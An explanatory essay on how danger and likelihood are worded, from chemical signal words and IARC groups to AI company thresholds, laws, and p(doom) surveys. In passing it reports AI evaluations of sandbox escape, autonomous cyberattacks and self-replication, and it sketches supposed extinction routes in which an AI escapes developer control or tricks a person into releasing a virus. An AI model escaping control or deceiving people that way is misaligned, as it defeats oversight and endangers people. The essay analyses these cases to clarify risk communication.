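Tone matters as well as word choice. In *The Perceived Urgency of Speech Warnings*, Elizabeth Hellier, Judy Edworthy and colleagues (2002) found that listeners rated the same signal words as more urgent when actors spoke them urgently. This slightly supports Nate Soares's claim that audiences pick up on how a speaker feels about a warning, although hearing a single word is very different from having a conversation with a senator.

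*Strength And Understanding Of Signal Words By Elementary And Middle School Students* noted that most of this research used college students. The ratings seem to carry over to at least one other language. In *Chinese perceptions of implied hazard for signal words and surround shapes*, 120 people from mainland China rated 16 Chinese signal words, and their perceptions of hazard were similar to those of Americans.

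On this evidence, ordinary readers understand that DANGER is worse than CAUTION, but they don't reliably infer finer distinctions from the words alone. Anyone who reports that an AI model has reached a level called "High" or "Critical" should expect readers to have the same difficulty and explain the level in the same sentence.

### Evidence of a hazard and size of a risk

The GHS makes an exception for chemicals that may cause cancer. It assigns "Danger" to known or presumed human carcinogens and "Warning" to suspected ones, so the stronger word means stronger evidence. Even a weak carcinogen is labeled "Danger" if there is excellent evidence that it causes cancer.

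The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classifies agents on the same principle. Group 1 means that an agent causes cancer in humans, Group 2A that it probably does, and Group 2B that it possibly does. Group 3 is for agents that IARC can't classify from the evidence. IARC groups agents by how sure its experts are that they can cause cancer under some circumstances, not by how many cancers they cause at the amounts people normally encounter.

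In October 2015, 22 experts convened by IARC put processed meat in Group 1, which already contained tobacco smoking and asbestos. They also estimated that each 50 grams eaten daily, roughly one hot dog, raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. *The Guardian* reported in its headline that processed meats "rank alongside smoking as cancer causes". The shared ranking reflects the strength of the evidence, but most readers would take the headline to be about the size of the risk.

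Absolute numbers give a very different impression. Cancer Research UK, a charity, calculated that about 56 of every 1,000 British people who eat the least processed meat would develop bowel cancer in their lifetime, compared with about 66 of every 1,000 who eat the most. That is ten extra cases per 1,000, an increase of about 18%. The WHO cited estimates that attributed about 34,000 cancer deaths a year worldwide to diets high in processed meat and about a million to tobacco. Three days after the announcement, the WHO had to explain that it hadn't told people to stop eating processed meat altogether.

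IARC's definitions had been public for decades, and its press material explained them. People still misunderstood them because the list put bacon next to cigarettes, and they read it as a ranking of dangers. The 18% figure added to the confusion, since few readers knew what it was a percentage of.

### "Dangerous" in the climate treaty

Diplomats have sometimes left "dangerous" undefined on purpose. Article 2 of the UN climate convention, which governments adopted in 1992, commits them to stabilising greenhouse gases at a level that prevents "dangerous anthropogenic [human-caused] interference with the climate system", but it specifies no temperature or concentration. They must reach that level within a time frame that lets ecosystems adapt naturally, keeps food production from being threatened, and allows economic development to continue sustainably.

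The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, declined to fill this gap with a number. It wrote in its 2001 report that the sciences could provide essential information for deciding what counts as dangerous, but that the decision itself was a value judgement to be made through social and political processes.

The IPCC had a good reason not to define "dangerous" climate change itself. Scientists can estimate how much land an island nation will lose at a given temperature, but no measurement can establish how much of that loss the rest of the world may accept in return for cheaper energy. People who agree on every estimate can still disagree about how much loss is acceptable, especially if only some of them live on the island.

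The panel instead organised the evidence so that others could decide how much warming was dangerous. Its 2001 report grouped the effects of warming under five "reasons for concern", such as damage to unique ecosystems and more extreme weather, and showed how each grew with temperature. By 2010 governments had agreed to keep warming below 2°C, while small island states pressed for 1.5°C. The 2015 Paris Agreement combined the two, with a limit "well below" 2°C and efforts to stay at 1.5°C. Governments also asked the IPCC what difference the extra half degree would make. It reported in 2018 that coral reefs would decline by a further 70–90% at 1.5°C and by more than 99% at 2°C.

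This arrangement kept the scientists from presenting a political choice as a scientific finding, but governments took 18 years to agree on a number, and emissions grew throughout. An AI company that has to decide within weeks whether to release a model can't wait that long, which is one argument for setting thresholds in advance.

### From dangerous capabilities to company thresholds

In early 2023 the group now called METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. That May, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Toby Shevlane and colleagues (2023) proposed making such "dangerous capability evaluations" routine. They also gave "dangerous" a fairly exact meaning, saying that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused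 it or that it pursued harmful goals itself.

Like the DANGER label on the high-voltage cabinet, their definition assumes that the safeguards have failed and describes what could happen next. That makes it useful for deciding which safeguards to build.

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 1.0 models on persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, spreading on their own, and reasoning about themselves. They found no strong dangerous capabilities but reported early warning signs.

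Companies added thresholds to decide what to do in response to a test score. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* explains the principle as "if-then" commitments, under which the company should introduce stricter safeguards if a model exceeds a certain level of ability. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and the current definitions of its two levels come from the second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are called CB-1 and CB-2. *CB Threat Models* sets out the first, and *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' policy documents, describes the second. California and the European Union have since written their own legal definitions.

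| Term | What it covers | Who decides whether it applies |
|---|---|---|
| High, for cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets, or automatically finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in real operations | An internal advisory group recommends, company leaders decide, and a board committee oversees them |
| Critical, for cybersecurity (OpenAI) | Building working attacks on unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or inventing and carrying out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal | The same people |
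| CB-1 (*CB Threat Models*) | Significantly helping people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage | Anthropic |
| CB-2 (ConductAtlas) | Doing the work of world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon | Anthropic |
| Catastrophic risk (California's SB 53) | A foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds | The developer assesses it; the state's attorney general can sue over violations |
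| Systemic risk (EU AI Act) | A risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, with a significant impact on the EU market through their reach or their effects on health, safety, rights or society | The developer must notify the European Commission, which can also designate a model itself |

### What the company thresholds leave to judgement

OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model rated High. For a model rated Critical, it also requires them during development, and its framework calls for halting further development until the company has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. Both levels concern "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars.

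The definitions rely heavily on imprecise words such as "many", "reasonably hardened" and "sufficiently minimize". OpenAI also tells its advisory group to use "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a test score alone doesn't settle the level. This is sensible because tests go out of date and better tools can draw more ability out of the same model, which is why the company treats any single result as a lower bound. But an outsider with the same scores can't work out what the company will decide.

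GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at Critical. On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security rules. By 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI had concluded that Astra did meet the threshold. Both announcements used the label "Critical", and OpenAI, unlike IARC, has no separate grade for strength of evidence, so readers could tell only from the verbs that the company had become more certain.

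The evidence in September was substantial. Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a newer test from 20 serious flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led tests, it also broke out of a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

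These results clearly match part of the definition. It is less clear whether they amount to "many" critical systems and flaws of "all severity levels", and OpenAI used its judgement to decide. If it erred, it erred on the side of caution, since the stricter level brought extra duties and delays.

OpenAI had more freedom in deciding what should follow. The framework's halt lasts until OpenAI itself has specified adequate safeguards, and on 1 September the company reported that the safeguards it had tested were sufficient for release. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the definition of Critical doesn't specify a sufficient refusal rate. Two weeks before the September report, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical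 capabilities* (2026) had acknowledged that the company needed an approach beyond its current framework.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. The decision is consistent with the distinction between hazard and risk. "Critical" described what Astra could do without safeguards, while OpenAI based the release on a judgement about what people could do with it once the safeguards were on. News reports blurred this distinction. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) had described "critical" as the level at which models are unsafe, and Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that Astra "represents a 'critical' cybersecurity risk". A reader of both articles could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had released a model it considered unsafe. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) used the word better, following it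 immediately with a plain account of what the model could do with the right tools and access.

OpenAI has described its levels inconsistently. In its *Strengthening cyber resilience*, a High model is one that can develop working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems or "meaningfully assist" with complex, stealthy intrusions. The framework refers to automating attacks, which goes well beyond assisting with them. OpenAI may also lower its safeguard requirements if a competitor releases a comparable model with weaker protection, provided that this doesn't meaningfully raise the overall risk, that it says so publicly, and that it stays more protective than the competitor.

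According to *CB Threat Models*, Claude Mythos Preview probably crossed Anthropic's CB-1 threshold, and the company responded with filters that check conversations in real time, controls on who may bypass them, and protection against theft of the model. Anthropic still considered the catastrophic risk in this category "very low but not negligible".

CB-2 changed in May 2026. The old wording, ConductAtlas reports, concerned help for "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". The new wording requires a model that could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic called this a clarification and said the new threshold would better track the threat it was worried about. That may be true, and the new wording is more specific. But the threshold also looks harder to meet, because a model could give an expert-backed team serious help without being able to replace the world's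 best specialists. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, so a claim that a model is "below CB-2" is hard to interpret without a date.

Critics question how far the thresholds bind the company. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin objects that version 3 dropped Anthropic's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop when it couldn't offer enough assurance about risk. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for published risk reports and outside reviewers. But at both companies, the organisation that builds the model also estimates the harm it could do and decides how much is acceptable. In the climate negotiations, separate groups did these two jobs.

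### The legal definitions

Legislators now make part of that decision. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53 a year later, in September 2025. This partly supports the drafter who told Soares that a milder bill might have become law, although another year of AI progress could also have changed minds.

SB 53 counts an incident only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escapes its developer's or user's control, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Large developers must publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and must report serious safety incidents to the state. They set their own capability thresholds, and the law doesn't require them to stop at any. Developers, and eventually courts, must also interpret the terms "foreseeable" and "material".

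The law's "catastrophic" covers much smaller incidents than OpenAI's "severe". An incident that seriously injured 60 people could qualify in California, while OpenAI's definition starts at thousands. Any fixed threshold also produces odd results for risks close to it. Anthropic has proposed federal legislation with similar figures, under which the government could block a model only if the risk was imminent as well as foreseeable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that the government could not block a model with a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage.

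The EU's AI Act instead presumes that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that put it in the "systemic risk" category if training it took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, though the developer can argue otherwise. Regulators can check this figure before anyone runs a safety test. But it is only a rough guide to ability, and a better training method could produce an equally capable model with less computation. Once a model is in the category, its developer must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

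The Act lets the developer judge what level of risk is acceptable, but the Commission can challenge that judgment. For cyberattacks, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* interprets systemic risk as enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for attackers. The framework, again, gives no number for "significantly".

### Two definitions applied to the network test

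In AISI's April test, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's framework doesn't govern Anthropic's models, but the result can be compared with its definition of High. The model automated an attack from beginning to end, but the network was small and weakly defended, so the test didn't show that it could do the same to a "reasonably hardened" target. It might still meet the definition's other criterion, automatically finding and exploiting flaws, if the flaws in the simulation resembled the ones that matter in real operations. On this test alone, a High rating is plausible but unproven. OpenAI's advisory group would be free to consider other evidence and conclude that the model meets the definition.

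It is harder to say whether the same result meets SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, and the testers left the attack to the model after the initial instructions. But catastrophic risk also requires a foreseeable and material chance of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. Cyberattacks can do that much damage. American officials put the damage from the NotPetya malware of 2017 at about $10 billion. However, NotPetya spread through companies around the world, while AISI's simulated target was a single small network with no patients, customers or money to lose.

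A reporter could accurately write that Mythos Preview "showed part of the ability that OpenAI classes as High, against a weakly defended target". Writing that the test found a "catastrophic risk" under Californian law would be alarmist, because AISI didn't measure how much damage an attack would do or how likely one is.

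## Saying how likely the harm is

In March 1951 the CIA told American policymakers that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording with him what odds they had meant. One had meant about 20 to 80, another 80 to 20, and the rest were somewhere in between. Kent described the episode in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964).

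Warnings about AI still use vague phrases for likelihood. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who sits on OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor. Two months later, in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he spoke of "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. The six-month period is clear, but one reader could take "a reasonable chance" to mean 5% and another 50%.

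### Words tied to numbers

Kent's remedy was calibrated language, a fixed set of words that each stand for a range of probability. He cut his first chart from 11 terms to five because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. He reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate, and banned adjectives in front of it, which ruled out "serious possibility". Some colleagues, whom he called the "poets", complained that he was giving language a bogus precision. They added that many readers were poets too and would miss the exact meaning however carefully he wrote. Kent admitted this and said he deplored it. Wark, in *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, surveyed intelligence analysts and found that they broadly agreed about "probable" but disagreed about much else.

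Other institutions have since adopted their own scales. The IPCC uses one for climate findings, and British intelligence analysts use another, called the Probability Yardstick. The same words stand for different numbers on the two scales.

| Word | Kent's chart | IPCC | UK analysts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost (or virtually) certain | 87–99% | 99–100% | 95–100% |
| Very (or highly) likely | 87–99% | 90–100% | 80–90% |
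| Likely | 63–87% | 66–100% | 55–75% |
| Unlikely | 20–40% | 0–33% | 25–35% |
| Very (or highly) unlikely | no separate term | 0–10% | 10–20% |

The IPCC's ranges overlap, so something "very likely" is also "likely", while the British ranges have gaps between them. The NCSC's written assessments normally follow the British scale. If the NCSC also used that scale when it forecast that an AI-powered ransomware attack on critical infrastructure was "highly likely" by 2028, it meant a probability of 80–90%, which leaves at least a 10% chance of no such attack by then.

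These scales work badly for unlikely disasters. On the IPCC's scale, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone is "very unlikely." A British analyst would call it "highly unlikely," and on Kent's chart it is "almost certainly not" going to happen. All three translations are correct, but they sound reassuring. Kent noticed the same problem when a 30% chance of something important is called "improbable," which makes it easy to dismiss. He thought writers could solve this only by using a few more words.

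Readers also interpret probability words in their own ways. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues gave 223 people sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. People's answers were closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, with "very likely" read as too low a probability and "very unlikely" as too high. This happened even when they could consult the IPCC's table of definitions, and their interpretations varied with their views about climate change. When the researchers printed the numerical range beside the word in each sentence, people's answers moved closer to the IPCC's definitions and they distinguished better between the terms.

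A 2014 study by Budescu and colleagues found the same pattern in 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. The printed range reduced the errors but did not eliminate them. If a writer uses the words alone, readers will tend to overestimate the chance of a "very unlikely" catastrophe and underestimate the chance of a "very likely" cyberattack. Adding the number in brackets takes almost no effort and helps with both errors.

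### What a p(doom) measures

A probability doesn't help much unless readers know what event, period and conditions it covers. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, putting the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time limit in the quoted statement. It also cites a report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Alexander (2026) recalls in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that Christiano once gave a "50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level. Averaging these figures would be meaningless because the first has no time limit, the second assumes no regulation or coordinated slowdown, and the third applies only once AI reaches human level.

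Estimates also differ in which harm they cover. In late 2025, 272 experts took part in the study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They judged that 18 of 24 risks from AI each had a more than 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years if business continued as usual. Their examples of a catastrophe were a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and cyberattacks could cause losses that large while leaving almost everyone alive.

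In a survey, at least, many people answer the same question. AI Impacts ran the 2022 survey in which a typical researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly severe. It collected answers for its latest round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

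For the main question, respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%. The mean was higher, at 18.3%, because a minority gave very large numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

The median had doubled since the 2023 survey, but the mean had risen by only about two percentage points. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 mean of 16.2%. People who have to guess tend to choose round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the middle respondent from 5% to 10%.

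The wording of the question also affects the answers. In 2023 AI Impacts asked some researchers the general version, others about extinction or disempowerment within the next 100 years, and others about the same outcomes resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI. It also asked people to divide 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, found that between 37.8% and 51.4% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on the question.

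According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer in 2023 was 5% for every version of the question except the one about losing control, which got 10%. The higher figure is odd because losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. The researchers who got that version may have given higher answers because it suggested a cause and made the disaster easier to imagine.

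The 2024 survey had a similar but even larger inconsistency. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. Asked when every occupation could be automated, they said 2098. The two events sound nearly the same, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year difference. Answers about extinction probably depend just as much on details that respondents barely notice.

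The answers also depend on who is asked and what kind of question they get. When the organisers of a public event at Harvard asked their audience an adapted version of the main question, the typical person chose the 40–60% band. The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI risk, so its answer is not good evidence of public opinion. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when they could answer in their own words. This doesn't contradict AI Impacts, since someone can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation.

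### Why 10% is not a measured rate

Anyone can check a weather service's forecasts of a 10% chance of rain by counting how many of those days were wet. If about one in ten was, the forecasts were accurate. Nobody can check an estimate of extinction risk this way. The survey's 10% is the middle answer from a group whose estimates in 2023 ranged from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes.

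That paper asked 241 language models the same question and got the figure in its title. That figure matches the human median, but the match adds little evidence because the models learned from text in which people discuss these estimates.

Geoffrey Hinton, who called Hubinger's figure not unreasonable, also told the BBC that "nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that Hinton "says that there is a 10 per cent chance". That wording makes Hubinger's guess, which Hinton was willing to tolerate, sound like a finding.

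An accurate sentence about the survey would be: "About half of the AI researchers who answered a survey in 2024 put the chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, at 10% or more." Unlike "AI has a 10% chance of killing us", this wording makes clear that the figure reflects researchers' opinions.

### Whether to give a number at all

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. They described three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can count past car crashes, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from the laws of physics. When neither method is available, forecasters have to use their judgement, and others can assess the estimate only by the forecasters' track record. There are no past cases of human extinction caused by AI, and there is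 no theory comparable to physics for predicting it.

A track record doesn't help much either in telling which forecaster is more accurate. If one gives a disaster a 1% chance each year and another gives it a 0.01% chance, both will look right in almost every year. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a government can't use such estimates to justify restricting what people do.

Other critics object that the numbers obscure how the disaster would happen. The Breakthrough Journal essay of November 2026 expresses distrust of "seemingly precise and empirical claims about catastrophic risk" and calls for examining the pathways and assumptions behind them. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News, in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that people must be able to prove or disprove a scientific claim.

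Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher, regretted taking part in an earlier AI Impacts survey. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers think existential risk is a concern. That is a good reason to run the survey, but it doesn't show that the answers are accurate.

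Defenders of numbers have a stronger argument, which is that refusing to give a probability only hides the judgement. A government that spends almost nothing on preventing extinction from AI is acting as if the chance is tiny or nothing would help, whether or not it writes down a figure. The Breakthrough Journal essay calls existential risks "far fetched", which is also a judgement about probability, but readers can't tell whether it means 1% or one in a million. Kent thought analysts used phrases like "serious possibility" because they were vague in this way. The analysts wanted to sound definite while choosing an expression that "absolves us completely of the responsibility".

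Some evidence suggests that numbers carry information that words lose. In 2018 the political scientist Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues analysed hundreds of thousands of forecasts from a tournament on world events. Rounding the forecasts into a few broad categories, like those on a verbal scale, made them less accurate, and the best forecasters lost the most accuracy. But the answers to those questions came within months, so the forecasters could learn from their mistakes, and nobody has had that kind of practice with forecasting extinction.

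The two sides are partly arguing about different uses of a number. It is a good way for Hinton to tell people what he thinks, because "10%" is easier to challenge than "a meaningful risk", but it is a poor basis for a law if nobody can explain where it came from. Even people who take the risk seriously can disagree about what follows from it. In the 2024 survey, 34% of researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI developed faster over the next five years, and another 34% said slower.

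### Multiplying the steps

One way to explain where a number came from is to break the disaster into steps and estimate each one. Suppose extinction requires five things to happen:

1. Someone builds AI that is far more capable than human experts.
2. It pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival.
3. It escapes its developer's control.
4. It obtains a weapon that could kill almost everyone.
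5. Nobody stops it in time.

If each step has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 3%. At 80% each, it is about 33%. A person who says 50% for each step and another who says 80% don't sound very far apart, but their final estimates differ about tenfold.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published a calculation of this kind in 2021, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* He gave six steps probabilities of 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%, and multiplied them to get about a 5% chance of existential catastrophe by 2070. He later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Neither figure is a measurement, but because he gave a number for each step, a sceptic can argue, for example, that the second 40% should be 4%.

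The method goes wrong if people estimate each step's chance without assuming that the earlier steps have happened. Davila Montenegro (2026) warns in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that the uncertainties may be linked, in which case simply multiplying guesses is misleading. For example, suppose there's a 50% chance that AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. If it does, each of five later steps has a 90% chance, and if it doesn't, each has a 10% chance. Each step then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying those five chances again gives 3%. The correct answer is about 30%, because all five steps are likely if AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. Links can also lower the answer. For example, an early attack could alarm governments into shutting the system down, which would make later steps harder.

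The more ways AI could cause extinction, the higher the total risk, even if each one is unlikely. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an attempt to make a killer virus would probably fail, because one misplaced piece ruins the whole thing. But people who fear extinction have more than one route in mind. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggested that an AI could trick a person into building and releasing a virus, and Nate Soares suggested that it could make new life forms in an automated laboratory. If three independent routes each have a 3% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 9%. With ten such routes, it is about 26%.

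Real routes are rarely independent, though. Larsen's and Soares's both need an AI much more capable than today's, so if nobody ever builds one, neither can happen. The survey of 272 experts shows how much this matters. If 18 risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 85%. If the catastrophes could only happen all together, it would be 10%. Nobody can tell from the separate estimates where in that range the overall chance lies, and several of the survey's categories overlap.

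People can get a low probability of harm by listing many steps that must all happen, and a high one by listing many routes that could each lead to it. A calculation is worth taking seriously if it includes both lists and shows which items depend on each other.

### Three successes in ten

In AISI's April test, Claude Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a different kind of number, a frequency that AISI counted, and anyone with the same model and network could repeat the test.

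The model succeeded in 3 of only 10 attempts. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate uncertainty in small samples, gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 60% for its true success rate, and the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method gives roughly 7% to 65%. Reporting that "it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts" therefore avoids the false precision of "it succeeds 30% of the time."

The same caution applies to comparisons. A newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, twice as many as the earlier version, but its Wilson interval runs from about 31% to 83% and overlaps a lot with the earlier version's. If two equally good models made 10 attempts each and had nine successes between them, their scores would differ by at least three successes over a third of the time. These 20 attempts therefore don't establish that the newer version was better, though other evidence may. Even GPT-6.2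 Astra's 12 out of 12 on the harder network is compatible with a true success rate of about 76%.

These intervals do not measure the chance of a real attack. Suppose a newspaper wrote that there was "a 30% chance that AI could take over your company's network". The 30% would apply only to a company with a network like AISI's, no active defenders, and an attacker who already had a way in and a suitable model without its safeguards. For every other company, the chance also depends on how often anyone tries. Another thousand laboratory attempts would narrow the interval but would not measure how often real attackers try.

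### "Could" and "cannot rule out"

Speakers who don't want to give odds often say "could", which has two meanings. Kent pointed out that "the Soviets could develop such a radar" may mean that they are able to, without suggesting that they are doing so. "Could" can also mean only that something is possible. AISI's test supports its conclusion that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, which is a claim about capability. "AI could kill everyone by 2030" is a claim about possibility, with no similar test behind it. A reader who sees both claims in one article may assume that the second is as well supported as the first.

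When "could" has its weaker meaning, a claim that something could happen is true whether the chance is one in two or one in a billion, and it remains true if the event never happens. This helps the speaker avoid blame but gives readers almost no help in deciding what to do. Adding "very well" or "potentially" changes the tone without giving any odds. Kent accepted a plain "possible" when nobody could estimate the odds of something important, but warned that readers would stop noticing the word if analysts used it for everything.

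"Cannot rule out" means that the speaker's evidence so far doesn't exclude something, so how informative it is depends on how hard the speaker looked. A company that has barely tested its model can't rule out much. When OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical level, the phrase was informative because the level had a written definition and OpenAI paused some work in response. Without a definition or any action, the same words would have meant little.

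The phrase "ruled out" needs the same care. The Breakthrough Journal essay describes a 2025 study by RAND, an American research institute, that tried to disprove various ways AI might cause human extinction. RAND excluded nuclear war as a cause of extinction because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone. The essay points out that there are enough to kill hundreds of millions of people, and perhaps billions. A headline saying that researchers had ruled out an AI nuclear apocalypse would falsely reassure readers.

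### How a warning becomes a deadline

Jacob Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He was reporting other people's belief, he said "could", and "by" covers any time up to the end of the decade. These details can disappear as people repeat the warning. "Builders believe AI could kill us by 2030" becomes "AI could kill us by 2030", then "AI will kill us in 2030", which is a prediction Coxon never made.

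Even careful outlets can change the period a risk estimate covers. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) correctly says that Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate covers "the next decade", but the summary above it says "this decade". That shortens the period from ten years to about four, which makes the implied danger in any one year more than twice as high.

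People can just as easily drop a forecast's conditions when they repeat it. Williams's reported estimate of a 70% chance of disaster within three years assumed no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Without that condition, it sounds as if disaster is likely whatever anyone does, although the estimate doesn't show how much regulation would help. If governments impose strict rules and no disaster happens, people who heard only "70% within three years" will think Williams has been proved wrong, even though his forecast didn't cover that situation.

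Davila Montenegro, a physicist who also works in science communication, argues that a date is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Predicting that a dangerous capability will exist by 2030 is different from predicting that someone will deploy it by then, that it will defeat every safeguard, and that it will kill everyone. He asks editors to keep qualifying words in headlines. Speakers can make that easier by putting the condition before the number, as in "If governments do nothing, I think there is a 70% chance," so that anyone quoting the number alone has to cut the start of the sentence.

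## Separating evidence, extrapolation and disagreement in official reports

Much of the difference between the best-known official and collective texts on AI risk comes from how their writers reached agreement. A researcher can post a warning on X without anyone approving the wording, but a government that wants other governments to sign a warning has to find words they will all accept, and the chair of a scientific panel has to deal with members who disagree about the science.

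### Who has to agree

In November 2023, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union backed a declaration at a summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK government published it as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The governments saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models and listed "unintended issues of control" among the possible causes, but they never used the word "danger". "Issues of control" could mean a chatbot that ignores an instruction or a machine that nobody can switch off, which may be why so many governments could accept it. The declaration contains no probabilities and no record of disagreement, as a government with doubts had to either get the wording changed or withhold its support.

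Journalists soon described the text in stronger terms. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) called it a "Declaration Of AI's Danger" in its headline and reported that the countries had agreed on "a potentially catastrophic risk to humanity", although they had not specified who would suffer the catastrophic harm.

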